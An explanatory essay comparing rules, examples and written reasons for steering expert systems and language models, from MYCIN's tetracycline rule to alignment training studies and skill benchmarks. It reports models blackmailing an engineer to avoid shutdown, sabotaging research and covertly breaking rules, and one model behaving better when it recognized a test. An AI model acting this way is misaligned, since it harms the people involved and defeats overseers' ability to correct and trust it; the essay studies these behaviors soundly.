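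A failed test is also harder to trace. With ripple-down rules, the expert can see which rule gave the wrong answer. The handler can't see which letter caused the mistake, but she can rerun the failed complaint forty times, leaving out a different letter each time. This takes little work, but it won't find the cause if two letters can each cause the same mistake, because one of them is always still included.

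## When do written rules or reasons work better than examples?

The insurer's letters show what its complaints handler decided, but rarely why. Most of MYCIN's rules also left out the reasons. This did little harm on ordinary cases, but it caused trouble when people tried to teach the rules, change them or apply them to something new.

### The tetracycline rule

One of the simplest rules in MYCIN was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. William Clancey recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that when he joined the project in January 1975, he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't see why it was correct. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained the age limit and the drug, but nothing about bones or teeth.

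Clancey ran into the problem again when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. When a user asked MYCIN "why?", it could only print the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that rule served. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey reports that physicians often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed. Others justified them so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they consciously took. So the engineers could not have captured the reasons just by taking better notes.

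Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were there for non-medical reasons. One rule linked alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, but only in patients over 17. Its author had assumed that children aren't alcoholics, and put the age condition first so that MYCIN would skip the question about alcoholism for them. A newcomer revising the rule could easily mistake the age limit for a medical finding.

A doctor who knows why a rule exists also knows when to break it. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline would cure it, she can accept the blackened teeth. Clancey's other example was a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by traveling to California's San Joaquin Valley. One year it appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organisms there. A doctor who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, which MYCIN's rules couldn't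 account for.

Clancey's group later reorganized MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, and needed many hours with the rules' original authors to work out what the rules were for. His account is good first-hand evidence, though he didn't measure how much time recorded reasons would have saved. He also acknowledged that MYCIN solved problems well without recorded reasons. Experts mostly go straight from the evidence to a likely diagnosis, and reason about causes when a case is unusual.

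### Recording the reasons as the system is built

In 1985, Robert Neches, William Swartout and Johanna Moore proposed having a program write the rules from the reasons. They built on an earlier system of Swartout's that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. It worked roughly like this:

1. The engineer enters facts about the field. For example, high calcium in the blood makes the heart more excitable, digitalis does the same, and too much of this can cause a fatal heart rhythm.
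2. Separately, the engineer enters general principles for solving problems. One is that if a finding adds to a drug's dangerous effect, the system should check for that finding and reduce the dose.
3. A program combines the two into working code, such as a check for high calcium that lowers the dose.
4. The program keeps a record of how it derived each piece of code.

If a doctor asked why the system needed information about calcium, it could use this record to explain the danger. The program used the same principle to write a check for low potassium, which has a similar effect on the heart. An engineer could change how the system handled such dangers by editing the principle and having the program rewrite the code, without finding every rule that depended on the principle.

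The tetracycline rule could have been derived from the fact that the drug discolors growing teeth and the principle that doctors should avoid lasting harm when a safer drug would work. If another drug turned out to discolor teeth, the engineer would only have to add that fact. The principle also allows for exceptions, because it doesn't apply when no safer drug would work.

Neches and his colleagues described a framework but didn't report a trial against an ordinary rule base, so they couldn't show how much maintenance it would save. Under the framework, experts also had to supply more, including facts and principles that Clancey's physicians struggled to state. Clancey later noticed that if an engineer replaces a rule of thumb with the exact conditions that justify it, the program needs more information about every case and no longer applies the rule in some situations where it might have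 helped.

A language model has already learned about teeth, calcium and many other things, so a company doesn't have to enter those facts. It can give the reason in a sentence and let the model infer what follows. Researchers can test whether models do this better than they learn from examples.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

The clearest comparison is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic researchers had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model acting as a company's email agent might learn that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and then blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage, and framing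 someone for a crime.

The researchers first generated plain demonstrations of an assistant facing a similar temptation, filtered out those in which it gave in, and trained Claude on the roughly 10,000 that remained. They then produced a second set in which the assistant also discussed its values and obligations. They told the model writing these responses to think carefully about ethics, be open about what it was doing and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so Claude saw only the responses. In a third set, the assistant faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to a user who described their own dilemma.

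| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good conduct with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain demonstrations had only a small effect, even though every one of them showed the right action in a situation much like the tests. The advice data contained one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of demonstrations and covered situations very different from the tests, yet it worked as well. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader assessment of bad behavior, while training on imitations of the tests did not reduce misbehavior outside them.

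The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the response to fit. Training on answers to users' dilemmas without this step gave a misbehavior rate of 19%, hardly better than with no training.

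All three sets consisted of examples, so the experiment compares examples that include reasons with examples that don't, rather than comparing reasons with examples. The responses with reasons also differed in other ways, because the model that wrote them was instructed to hold particular values. Claude may have learned a more conscientious character from them, and the arguments themselves may have mattered less. Anthropic's researchers also designed the tests they used on the company's models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that good scores can't rule out bad behavior in untested situations.

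They came closer to teaching principles directly by training a model on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the material was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. When they turned the documents into questions and answers, models recalled the contents less accurately. The stories were still a kind of example, with narration that explained what the characters were thinking.

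The insurer could try the same thing by adding a sentence of explanation to each letter, but it should be wary of asking the handler to reconstruct her reasons from memory. Anthropic's reasons came from a document that its staff had written and could check, whereas people explaining their own past decisions often make up something plausible. If the handler says she paid a customer because of a long delay, when the real reason was that the company had lost his file twice, a model that follows her explanation will wrongly pay every customer who waited. Reasons for the insurer's policies are safer because the insurer can decide those itself. For example, it accepts a funeral director's letter because it doesn't want grieving relatives to wait for official paperwork. A model that knows this might also accept a letter from a hospital, so the insurer has to decide whether it wants that.

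### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment goes further and dispenses with demonstrations written by people. Melody Guan and colleagues described the method in late 2024:

1. A model that reasons before it answers receives a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy. It works out what the policy requires and answers accordingly.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
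3. The researchers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune a model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it without being shown it.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a grader with access to the policy approves.

The resulting models resisted attempts to trick them better than GPT-4o did, and they refused harmless requests less often. But GPT-4o didn't reason before answering, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of reasoning. The method also worked outside the training cases, since models trained only on ordinary English requests did about as well on requests in other languages or in code as models also trained on such requests.

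In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used the method against covert rule-breaking, such as withholding information from a user. Training OpenAI's o3 on a short set of principles and the reasons for them reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests not used in training. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the trained model more often recognized that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did.

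What a model learned before this training still affects its behavior. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in such models to the base model, meaning the model before any safety training. Kutasov and colleagues similarly concluded that Claude had misbehaved because its safety training contained few cases in which it acted as an agent, so it relied on what it had learned earlier, including how AIs behave in science fiction.

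### Do expert-written procedures help?

Companies also write procedures for agents to follow at work. A common format is the "skill," a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples, which the agent opens when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Each agent attempted every task with and without skills that people had chosen for it, and an automatic test checked the result.

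The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models learn much more in training about programming and mathematics than about tasks like processing a particular scientific signal. The most useful skills contained details that an agent couldn't have guessed, such as a quirk in a data source or the exact format of a file. An agent couldn't guess an insurer's private policies either.

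Compact and standard-length skills raised success by about 20 points, while long, comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. This is a good reason to stop adding to a growing instruction file.

On three combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before starting the task. The table shows how each kind of skill changed the success rate, in percentage points.

| Agent and model | Skills written by the agent | Expert-curated skills |
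|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 | +24.8 |

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Some of these skills contained mistakes that the agent had stated confidently and then followed. But sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, or writing them took effort away from the task, so the results in the table make the advice look worse than it was.

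Models can write useful guidance when they have something to learn from. GPT-4o wrote some from 320 expert tutoring chats, and the notes in Zhang and colleagues' ACE system came from a model's own attempts at similar tasks. The agents in *SkillsBench* had only the task and what they already knew. Several groups are developing ways for agents to improve skills through practice, but *SkillsBench* has changed since some of them ran their tests, so *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that its own scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

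*SkillsBench* probably overstates how much skills help in general, because it excluded proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and gave each agent skills suited to its task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticizes the common practice of giving agents suitable skills, because a working agent has to choose from whatever skills its owner has installed. It proposes a test to compare the two situations but doesn't yet report results. *SkillsBench* also had no group of agents that received only worked examples, so it shows that procedures help, but not whether they help more than examples. ACE made a more direct comparison, and its written notes helped a model more than demonstrations did.

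Skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by as much as 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, or replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by itself. Li and colleagues traced these failures to procedures that gave one correct method without specifying when it applied. They recommend that each skill state its limits and offer a simpler alternative. The tetracycline rule likewise didn't specify when a doctor should ignore it.

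### OpenAI retires its style rules

OpenAI changed its mix of rules and reasons on October 29, 2026, when it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version that had a section on the model's default conversational style, which was to be warm, empathetic and helpful, and another on formatting, including the use of bullet points. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision dropped much of the detailed style guidance. The Spec now starts from five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and caring about those affected.

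OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in the new constitution for Claude it published in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes the constitution as teaching the model how to think as well as what to do.

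The revision shows what OpenAI believes, but not yet whether it is right. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the new text. OpenAI also kept firm safety boundaries and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Style is a sensible place to remove rules, because a slightly wrong tone seldom does lasting harm and users can ask for a different one.

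The change may also be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have answers that would be obvious under almost any reading of the Spec, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The refund desk's first five examples had the same flaw, because both of its possible policies would have paid those customers. Values need examples of difficult cases to show what they imply in practice.

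### The case for fixed rules

People affected by a decision may prefer a rule to good judgment. If the insurer promises $50 to anyone whose claim takes longer than 20 days, a customer can count the days and a regulator can search the records for customers who waited longer and got nothing. A customer who was promised only fair treatment of delays can do no more than argue that the insurer was unfair. People can also object to a written rule before it harms anyone, whereas they may not discover a policy implicit in forty example letters until the model has applied it to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a version of this argument for publishing the Spec, calling for a clear public framework and for AI that more people can understand and help shape.

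A model's judgment is also harder to predict than a fixed rule such as a 20-day deadline, because it can change when the supplier updates the model. Guo found that a newer version of Claude reviewed papers much more harshly under the same instructions.

Reasons can also help a model justify breaking a rule, or help someone manipulate it into doing so. In one of Anthropic's tests, an untrained model acknowledged that using the affair as leverage could be considered blackmail, but went ahead because being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its assigned goal. A customer could tell the insurer's model that the purpose of a limit doesn't apply to him. Clancey's doctor was right to break the tetracycline rule, but she could see the child and would be held responsible for the result.

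Models don't follow every instruction, so a rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee what the model will do. An auditor who reads "pay $50 after 20 days" learns what the insurer intended, but has to check the model's letters to find out what it did. If the limit is fixed, ordinary code should calculate the delay and the payment, and the model should only write the letter.

Recorded reasons can also make a rule easier to challenge. A doctor who learns that the tetracycline rule is meant to prevent damage to teeth can dispute whether that harm justifies withholding the drug. Clancey came to see these reasons more as a record of why the designers chose a rule, which its users can question and revise, than as proof that the rule is correct.

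The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more effort to write than general standards but less to apply, because someone has to work out what a standard means in each case. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same kind of case comes up often. An insurer that handles thousands of late claims should write down the deadline, but it would waste effort writing a rule for every disaster that might happen once.

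### Matching the method to the task

The table applies the evidence to four kinds of task. "Evidence" means a study or a working system is relevant to the entry, though often in a different field from the one where a company would use it. "Argument" means the entry rests on reasoning alone. Few studies have compared all three methods on the same task, so the entries in a row don't come from a single comparison.

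| Task | Rules | Examples | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed legal limits | Best, preferably in ordinary code, because people can check and change them easily. **Argument** | Poor. Models given 100 or 200 examples of an exact rule still got many new cases wrong. **Evidence** | Help people revise the limit, but may encourage a model to make exceptions. **Argument** |
| Tone | Slightly worse than examples when 16 people tried both with GPT-4. **Weak evidence** | Best. With seven texts per writer and the right training, a small model imitated style better than GPT-4 did. **Evidence** | May be enough if the model's usual tone already suits the company. **Argument** |
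| Diagnosis | A good start, but experts' rules for soybean diseases often ranked similar diseases wrongly. **Evidence** | Better with hundreds of diagnosed cases, as in the soybean study, though experts helped there too. **Evidence** | Help when a disease appears in an unexpected way, like the meningitis carried by the wind. **Argument** |
| Rare emergencies | Good for emergencies that someone foresaw. **Argument** | Poor if the expert rarely got into trouble. Autopilots copied from smooth pilots could fail completely in unfamiliar situations. **Evidence** | Promising. Training on reasoned advice improved Claude's conduct in very different situations, but these were ethical dilemmas. **Indirect evidence** |
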